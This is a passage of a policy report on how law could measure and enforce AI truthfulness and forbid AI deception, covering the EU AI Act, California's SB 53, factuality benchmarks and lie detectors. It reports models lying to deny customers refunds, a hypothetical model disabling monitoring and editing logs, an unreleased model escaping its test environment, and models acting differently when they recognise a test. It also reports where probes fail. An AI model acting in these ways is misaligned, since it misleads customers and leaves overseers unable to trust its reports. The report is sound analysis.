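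Authorities have also pursued companion chatbots under older consumer law. In June 2025, a group of consumer organisations complained to the FTC and state officials about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. That August, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio had misled people by marketing chatbots as mental health tools. Paxton alleged that chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and invented qualifications. Neither the complaint nor the investigation needed a law about AI, because a false claim to be a therapist would very likely meet the FTC's test of a material, misleading representation. The main effect of a law that specifically bans such claims is to save the authority from proving that they were likely to affect consumers' choices.

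### Deceptive techniques under the EU's AI Act

The EU has banned a much broader category of deception, but only where it does serious damage. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". An authority must then establish each of the following:

- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
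- It does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

The ban applies to companies that sell, supply or use such a system. The maximum fine, the heaviest in the Act, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

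A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to extract money clearly falls under the ban, and the European Commission uses a similar example in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Emma's claim to be a woman in Ohio would not violate the ban by itself, but it might if it were used to persuade a user to hand over their savings. Air Canada's refund answer would almost certainly fall outside the ban, since a loss of a few hundred dollars is unlikely to count as significant harm.

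The wording leaves it unclear whether somebody must have intended the deception, because "purposefully" suggests that they must, while "the effect" suggests otherwise. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system can use deceptive techniques even if neither its provider nor its deployer meant it to deceive. The guidelines explain that a system may similarly learn manipulative tactics because its training data contains many examples of them, or because manipulating human reviewers gets it better ratings.

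The guidelines treat hallucinations more leniently. A false answer that a generative model produces by mistake is not generally a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has told users about this limitation. Evans and colleagues make a similar distinction when they redefine a lie as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit. A sales model that has learned to exaggerate could therefore fall under the ban in Article 5(1)(a) even if no employee planned it. An invented drug dose could fall outside the ban even if it killed a patient, because it benefits nobody.

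This line is reasonable for a ban with such large fines, but it is much harder to apply than a rule against claiming a medical licence. Investigators could rarely tell from one conversation whether a false statement was an accident or a learned tactic, so they would need many conversations and perhaps access to the model. They would also have to show what people would have decided without the deception. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "purposefully" more narrowly than the Commission does.

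### When a model deceives its own developer

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, addresses AI systems that deceive their developers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is a frontier model deceiving its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the law covers only the largest systems.

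Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For example, a model working on its developer's code might switch off a monitoring tool and edit the log to hide this. That is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, but the developer must still judge whether it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and two companies could reasonably judge the same event differently.

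The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

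California's SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them, but it does not prohibit the deception. A developer that reports on time has complied with this duty, however alarming the incident. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

The difference makes sense because a company can control what it publishes, but no developer can yet guarantee that a model will never deceive it. Fining a developer for each deception it found would discourage it from looking, and the state would learn less. A reporting duty has a weaker version of the same problem, since a company that monitors its models carelessly will discover fewer incidents. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside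 the company circumvents oversight.

The definitions also leave gaps. KQED reports that incidents at OpenAI fell outside SB 53. It also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from an isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes without hurting anyone, the developer may have nothing to report unless the model used deception to escape.

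## Can truthfulness be measured well enough to enforce?

An inspector can search a chatbot's logs to find out whether it claims to hold a medical licence. To enforce a general truthfulness standard, the inspector would have to measure how often the chatbot is wrong. Testers can do this well for narrow subjects with a reliable official record, such as an airline's fare rules. They cannot yet give a general-purpose chatbot a single error rate that would be fair to enforce, because the rate depends on the questions, the grader and how "I don't know" answers are scored.

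### How a factuality test works

In a factuality test, testers choose questions, decide on a reference answer to each, and grade the model's replies against those answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the firm Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or removes any that are ambiguous or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several right answers, so the program changed it to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020.

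The model cannot search the web during the test, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct, 28 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis calculates three main figures from these grades:

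- Accuracy = correct / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. A model that got 990 of 1,000 questions right and the other ten wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although 99% of its answers were correct.

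Accuracy can mislead in a different way. The table compares two invented models on the same 1,000 questions.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 350 | 50 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 87.5% | 10% |
| Share of its answers that are false | 37% | 9% |
| Net score | 25 | 45 |

The bold model scores higher on accuracy, yet it states seven times as many falsehoods. Real models show the same pattern. In the first results, which Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but it guessed less often and so had the best net score, which was only 4.8.

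Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that, as of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had hallucination rates of only 4%, so each answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly. The most accurate model therefore did not give the fewest wrong answers, and a regulator would have to decide whether high accuracy or few wrong answers matters more.

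A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A better legal standard would limit the share of a system's answers that are false and, separately, how often it may abstain.

### A penalty for guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to how tests are scored. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its grading scale might still place an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would help while guessing still raises a model's place in the main rankings.

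Their remedy is to change how the existing tests are scored. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so guessing below the threshold loses points on average. When t is 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. If a model is 95% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

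With this penalty, the bold model in the table would score −2,550 over the 1,000 questions and the cautious model would score 50. Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29 for every 100 questions, which is lower than if it had answered none. This comparison is unfair because AA-Omniscience deducts only one point for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and the model might have abstained more if it had known about the higher penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the threshold. An auditor could then vary it and check that the model makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

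A regulator could set the confidence threshold at 0.5 for film trivia and 0.99 for drug doses, where each error would carry a 99-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match the penalty to real harm in a general test, because the harm depends on the user and the purpose. Matching the penalty to harm would be easier for a chatbot with only one job.

The penalty works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Access to a search engine reduces errors, but it does not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

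Longer answers also complicate the scoring. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, but acknowledge that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. If each statement in an answer has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 20 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood. A law that allowed a 1% error rate would therefore have to specify whether the rate applies to statements or to whole answers.

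### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a law allowed fewer than one false answer in 1,000. If a chatbot's true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, its chance of answering n random questions without an error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 3,000. A chatbot that answers about 3,000 representative questions without an error has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit. If it makes one error, the test needs about 4,700 questions to show this, and if it makes two, about 6,300.

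A test that requires 3,000 answers without an error would fail many good systems. A chatbot that makes one error in 2,000 answers, half the rate the law allows, would pass only 22% of the time. Even a chatbot with a tenth of the allowed error rate would fail about a quarter of the time. A longer test is fairer because, with 10,000 questions, the regulator could allow up to four errors, and the second chatbot would almost always pass.

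Retakes create the opposite problem by making it easier to pass by chance. A chatbot exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-question test once, but a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts with new questions each time. A regulator would have to limit the attempts or combine all the results.

The numbers also apply only to the subject tested. AA-Omniscience averages about 143 questions per topic, so a perfect score on one topic would show only that the model's error rate there is below about 2%. To show that a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose less than once in a million answers, testers would need about three million questions, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as a program that blocks any dose above the official maximum.

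### Faulty questions, leaks and graders

The sampling arithmetic assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask. AA-Omniscience uses questions that only an expert could answer. When version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Its error rates are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor measure of how often ordinary users receive false answers. Users ask easier questions and often have web search, but they also ask vague questions of the kind that Artificial Analysis rewrites or removes. A regulator could sample real conversations instead, if it could protect people's privacy, but few of those conversations would include questions on which an error is dangerous.

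If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can score higher than it would on new questions. Artificial Analysis checks for this by publishing some questions and keeping others private. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. That is good evidence that published answers had not inflated the scores. The comparison could not reveal a leak of the private questions, which a tester may have to send through the developer's own servers. Developers would have more reason to exploit a leak if their right to sell a product depended on the result, so a regulator should write new questions for each test.

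Automated grading makes large tests affordable, but it is too unreliable to enforce a strict limit by itself. Jackson and colleagues chose their grading model because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of true answers as false, a flawless chatbot would appear to make 30 errors in 3,000 answers, so people would have to review every answer the grader rejected. False answers that the grader accepts are harder to find, because nobody normally rereads the answers that passed. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders may sometimes accept a wrong answer that is a bluff. If the grader misses half of all falsehoods, a test needs about 6,000 questions without a detected error to support the same conclusion as 3,000 would if the grader missed none.

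The reference answers can be wrong too. If 15 of them are out of date, a perfectly truthful chatbot will fail 15 questions. The theory of hallucination has a similar gap between truth and the record. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the mathematical framework in Kalai and Vempala's earlier work defines a fact as a statement in the model's training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. This simplification is reasonable for a proof, but a law based on it would penalize true statements that are missing from the training documents.

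### Error rates in everyday use

Field studies use questions closer to the ones people ask. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, came from audiences' own searches. In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They called an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

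The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. But that figure includes poor sourcing, which affected 31%, and missing context, which affected 14%. Only 20% had significant problems with accuracy, including inaccurate quotations.

The choice of measure even changed which assistant did worst. Gemini had at least one significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. But it did best on factual accuracy, not counting the separate rating for quotations. Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 14% of Gemini's answers, 16% of Perplexity's, 18% of Copilot's and 20% of ChatGPT's. A law against false statements and a law requiring proper sources would have penalised different companies.

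The study has some weaknesses as a measure of truthfulness. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The journalists worked for organisations with an interest in how AI companies treat that material, though the central team checked the ratings for consistency. The results are also old by AI standards. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its first study and this one, and developers have since replaced the models.

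*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a more recent study of AI answers about voting, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good conducted before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Its researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers from seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were inaccurate or outdated, as were about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

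NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the method, saying part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. Anthropic explains that Claude learns from a fixed body of data and needs web search to find recent developments, so a version without search could easily give an outdated deadline. But if the results on the website were comparable, the missing safeguards cannot explain most of the errors. A legal test could avoid this dispute by using each product as customers receive it and recording the settings. The test would still have to cover the developer interface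 separately, because other companies build chatbots on it.

Studies of election answers also report very different error rates. Gardner's study found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its questions, including those about candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one such error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Forum AI tested Grok, which Gardner's study did not, and the two studies used different questions. A law that limited errors to 10% of election answers would therefore be unworkable without an official test. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that different users can receive different answers, so even an official test would have to use more than one kind of account.

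### Which statements can examiners settle?

Whatever the test, examiners can grade some kinds of statement much more reliably than others.

| Kind of statement | Example | What can settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | The last day to register to vote | An official record | The record may change or contain mistakes |
| Mathematical theorem | There are infinitely many prime numbers | A proof-checking program | The formal version must match the claim in words |
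| Forecast | There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow | The outcomes of many forecasts | One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong |
| Contested science | Minimum wages reduce employment | Reviews of the evidence, but only for what experts think now | Experts may disagree or all be wrong |
| Value-laden claim | Viktor Orbán is a dictator | Records, but only for the facts behind the claim | People apply the word differently |

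The EBU results roughly follow this order. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 40% of answers about whether Orbán is a dictator. But recorded facts can be difficult when they change quickly. Journalists found such problems in 47% of answers about the death toll in Myanmar, even though the EBU told them to judge each answer by what was known on the day the assistant gave it.

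Machine-checked proofs offer the most certainty. A proof-checking program follows fixed rules to confirm that every step is valid, so an examiner does not need to understand the argument. But someone still has to confirm that the checked theorem matches what the chatbot said in ordinary language. For example, a chatbot could prove a result about whole numbers and tell the user it holds for all numbers.

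Examiners can grade forecasts in bulk. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain on 1,000 days, it should rain on about 700 of them. This property is called calibration, and it is not enough on its own. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. A system that always gives 30% scores 0.21, while an equally well-calibrated system that gives 80% on likely rainy days and 10% on likely dry ones scores about 0.11. A regulator could set a maximum score for weather forecasts, but would need decades of results to grade predictions about presidential elections.

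Examiners can test whether an answer about contested science describes the disagreement fairly. They can also check the facts behind a value-laden claim such as "Orbán is a dictator", including whether Hungary held an election in a given year. Neither method produces an error rate for the claim itself, and an examiner who marks the claim about Orbán true or false is grading the chatbot's political views.

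### When the system knows more than its examiners

All these tests rely on examiners who can recognise the right answer. Evans and colleagues expect recognising it to become harder as AI systems grow more capable. In the extreme case, they compare the examiner to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The examiner might accept a falsehood too subtle to notice, or reject a truth that sounds absurd.

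Marking true answers as wrong could do lasting damage, because developers train their models to pass. Suppose the reference answers are wrong on 2% of questions. A system that answered every question correctly would score 98%, while one that also reproduced the examiners' mistakes would score 100%. If the limit were one error in 1,000, only the second system could go on sale. A regulator should therefore not demand a lower error rate from a system than it can achieve in its own reference answers.

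Many claims are much easier to check than to discover. An examiner can run a proof through a checking program even if they could never have found it themselves. A chemist can carry out a reaction that a system predicts, and a librarian can look up a quotation. Examiners can also ask questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the result of a clinical trial that is about to report. Neither the examiner nor the developer can have those answers in advance.

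Evans and colleagues suggest that where no such check exists, people could supervise a system with help from other AI systems, which could find relevant documents or point out contradictions in an answer. But a helper could make the same mistake it is supposed to catch, since accurate models often make the same errors as each other. On a question such as why the Roman Republic fell, a better system may give a better answer than any historian, but a test would measure only how closely it agreed with the historians.

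### Where a numerical limit could work now

A numerical limit on false answers is practical when someone keeps a complete and current record of the facts, most questions have one right answer, and testers can find out what users ask. A company's chatbot meets all three conditions when it answers questions about the company's own prices, refund rules and opening hours. Air Canada, for example, could draw test questions from its customers' conversations and grade the answers against its website. A limit of one false answer in 1,000 would be demanding, but testers could check whether the chatbot met it.

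Voting dates, polling hours and identification rules are also suitable, because election offices publish them. Regulators could start with a looser limit of fewer than one false answer in 100. About 300 correct answers in a row are enough to show that a chatbot meets it, so separate tests for all 50 states would take 15,000 questions. Judging by the October results, several leading chatbots would have failed. They could comply by searching the official website before answering or by sending the voter there.

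Citations don't need to be sampled, because software can check whether every court case in an answer exists and whether every quotation appears in its source. A legal research tool could therefore face a limit close to zero for invented cases. The limit should not cover whether a real case supports the argument, because that is a matter of interpretation. Similarly, a test can establish whether a chatbot correctly states the dose on a drug's official label, but the right dose for a particular patient may depend on age, weight, kidney function and other medicines.

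Breaking news, contested science and political judgements do not meet the conditions. Neither does a general-purpose chatbot as a whole, because its overall error rate depends mainly on the mix of questions in the test. A regulator could still test such a chatbot on voting rules or drug labels and apply the limit only to those topics.

Any limit on false answers would also need a limit on refusals, as in China's official test, because otherwise the easiest way to comply is to answer fewer questions. An average refusal rate could hide higher rates for some users. In Gardner's study, 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Regulators would therefore have to apply the refusal limit to each language separately.

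## Can deception by an AI system be detected reliably enough to forbid it?

An examiner can enforce a limit on false answers by comparing what a chatbot said with a record of the facts. To enforce a ban on deception, the examiner would usually also have to show that the system represented one thing as true and said another, or that something in its design selected statements because they mislead. Researchers can demonstrate both in controlled tests, but no current method can prove that a particular answer in a real conversation contradicted what the system represented as true. A ban would be easier to enforce if it depended on how answers affect users and on how the company trained and instructed the system.

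Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer who is owed a refund that none is available. What a regulator must prove depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the regulator must prove | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The answer was false | The airline's fare rules |
| Honesty | The chatbot also believed otherwise | Its answers to neutral questions, or its internal activity |
| Non-deception, based on intent | It also gave the answer in order to mislead | What it would have said in other circumstances |
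| Non-deception, based on effects | The answer was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters | The conversation and the fare rules |

### Asking the model twice

One way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a large honesty test on this idea. It has 1,500 cases, 500 of them private so that the researchers can notice if a model does better on the published ones. Each case concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has three steps:

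1. Testers ask the model about the fact in neutral terms, three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
2. In a separate conversation, they give the model a role or goal that a false statement would serve, and see what it says about the same fact.
3. A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. If the claim made under pressure contradicts the neutral one, the reply counts as a lie. Evasive replies do not.

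Comparing the neutral answer with the truth gives a separate score for accuracy.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in about 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, on a scale from −1 to 1. These correlations do not show that computing power causes lying, because developers also make different choices in later training.

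Newer results suggest that those choices matter a great deal. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses the private cases, the share of cases without a lie ranges from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% in its "thinking" mode, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 53%. These scores somewhat overstate every model's honesty, because evasions and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25 to 35% of replies, count as not lying. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a project that tested seven newer models, reports that most of them still fit the old trend, but two, which were among the most accurate, were much more honest than it predicts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found large differences in honesty between models of similar size and accuracy.

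MASK's scenarios are often far from consumer law, and some are just requests for disinformation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a closer match, KnownLieBench. It has 112 customer service cases, such as airline refunds, security deposits and insurance claims, and a written rule determines what each customer is owed. The model first answers a neutral question about the customer's entitlement. If it answers correctly, it is given a business goal that favours refusing the customer, with no instruction to lie, and talks to a simulated customer.

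On average, the 18 models lied in about a quarter of the conversations where the customer was owed something. GPT-5.5 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of them and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, lied almost as often. When the researchers told the models to deny the entitlement, the average rose to about 69%, but GPT-5.5 still never lied. A law that forbids chatbots to deny known entitlements would therefore demand something that at least one developer can achieve.

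### Does a neutral answer show what a model believes?

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not pressured to say something else. They do not claim that models have beliefs in the human sense. To check their labels, they followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question designed to remove the pressure, and its account of whether it had lied matched their label in about 84% of cases.

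In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether deception can be detected reliably, partly because a prompt may change what a model believes instead of giving it a reason to lie. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini admit otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen contradicted its usual answer, but may have been sincere.

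The model may also treat the situation as fiction. In one MASK case, it plays a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the president asks whether they are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a thriller, describing its posture and steady voice. MASK counts this as a lie, although an author who writes such a scene is not lying to anyone. When the prompt supplies the fact, as it does here, the testers also assume that the model believes it, and do not ask a neutral question to check.

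These doubts matter less for a customer service chatbot. Suppose a chatbot reads a customer's record and, when asked a neutral question, correctly answers that she is owed a refund, but then tells her that she is not. She loses the money whatever the chatbot believes, and she has not agreed to take part in a story. A legislature could define the relevant belief as the chatbot's answer to the neutral question. But a company could get around this definition by training its model to give the false answer in both settings, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion.

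Comparing two answers does have one advantage over testing for truth, because the examiner need not know which answer is right. Suppose a chatbot tells most people that economists disagree about minimum wages, but tells visitors to an employers' website that minimum wages certainly destroy jobs. The examiner can show that the answer changes with the audience without settling the economics. (Ren and colleagues left disputed subjects out of MASK, so nobody has shown how well their method works on them.)

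### Detectors that read internal activity

Another approach is to look for signs of lying inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple program that multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers train the probe on examples labelled honest or dishonest to set the weights, then choose a threshold above which it flags an answer. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

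The reported accuracy of such probes is fragile. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested this probe and two other detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors had median scores of 81 to 85%. When the researchers had trained the models to hide something, the scores fell to between 50% and 65%. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 82% on the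 trained models. That score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had kept only the examples in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

There is some good news in the same study. On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

But a probe may have learned to recognise something that merely accompanies lying in its training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on simple sums with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Almost every existing probe they tested rated the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because it was detecting whether the answer followed the instruction. All the existing probes failed at least one of three such tests. The team's own probe passed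 all three, but they had designed its training examples with these tests in mind, and they expect that other confusions remain.

Detection is harder when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on records of AI agents carrying out tasks with tools such as email and shopping sites. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a probe caught all 37 runs in which an agent had made a false report. At 2% it caught 57% of them, and at 1% only 19%. The false alarm rates apply to each turn of a run, and the runs averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a probe with a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs.

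### The shortage of reliable examples

All these error rates, including a false alarm rate of 1%, mean little unless somebody knows which examples were honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. Their main concern is strategic deception, in which a system says something because it will produce a false belief.

They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have acquired a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to vary the circumstances, for example by seeing whether the dog stops whining when its owner is plainly sceptical.

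Apparent lies can also turn out not to be attempts to deceive. In an early version of one dataset, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. When Google's Gemma 3 gave a wrong answer, it often added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, which would defeat the purpose of a trick. The wrong answer may have been a way to refuse while following the instruction about format.

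Cooney and colleagues tried to produce better examples. They trained models to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing this when asked. They checked whether the assumption affected other tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's sex. The newer of their two base models acted on the assumption in 78% of these checks, so it had probably learned more than a fixed denial.

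Even so, they acknowledge a circular problem. Showing that a model believes something it denies is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they can already expose in some other way. An expert witness could therefore report how often a detector errs on known examples, but not how often it errs on the kind of lie in dispute.

### What a 1% false alarm rate means

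Suppose, generously, that a regulator has a detector that catches 73.2% of lies and flags only 1% of honest answers. Its usefulness depends on how common lies are. The table shows what happens when the regulator runs it on a million answers.

| Share of answers that are lies | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 183,000 | 7,500 | 96% |
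| 1 in 100 | 7,320 | 9,900 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 732 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |

If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, about 14 of every 15 flagged answers are honest. For half of the flagged answers to be lies, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%.

Judging the chatbot as a whole does not solve the problem. The detector would flag 1% of answers from a chatbot that never lies and 1.07% from one that lies once in 1,000 answers. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know the false alarm rate very precisely for that model and the questions its users ask.

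Detectors are more useful where lies are common, as they are for some models in KnownLieBench, or for choosing which conversations to examine. In the third row of the table, staff could find most of the lies by reviewing 10,722 flagged answers instead of a million. Cooney and colleagues call this supporting role the "weak hope" for lie detectors and think it is plausible. Their "strong hope" is that detectors could support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, which they consider far beyond current methods. A penalty based on a detector alone would require that level of confidence.

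### Models that recognise tests

Certification depends on a system behaving the same way in tests as it does with customers, but models can often tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones with moderate success. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AI Security Institute comparison of two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. An examiner who searched transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.5 was the more aware model.

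Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and those that mention being tested often behave more safely. This could distort a certificate even if nobody at the company intended it. Suppose a model lies in 10% of real conversations and 10% of tests it doesn't recognise, but never in a test it recognises. Examiners will measure a lie rate of 5.5% if it recognises 45% of tests, and 1% if it recognises 90%.

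Tests can also err in the other direction, making a model look less honest than it is with customers. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the author of various prompts probably had. For MASK prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer, sometimes one who specializes in AI safety. A model that treats a scenario as an exercise may play the part of a liar because the exercise involves nobody who could be deceived.

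Examiners can reduce the problem by basing test cases on real customer conversations and checking a sample of conversations after release. They can also run the same case in versions that look more and less like a test, and should not rely on the certificate if the lie rate changes between versions. Smith and colleagues suggest such measurements as a practical alternative to detecting deception, because the measurements require no conclusion about what the model believes or intends.

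### Proving deception without proving belief

A legislature could avoid the question of belief, as the FTC's test for deception does. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows what evidence under such a test might look like for an AI agent.

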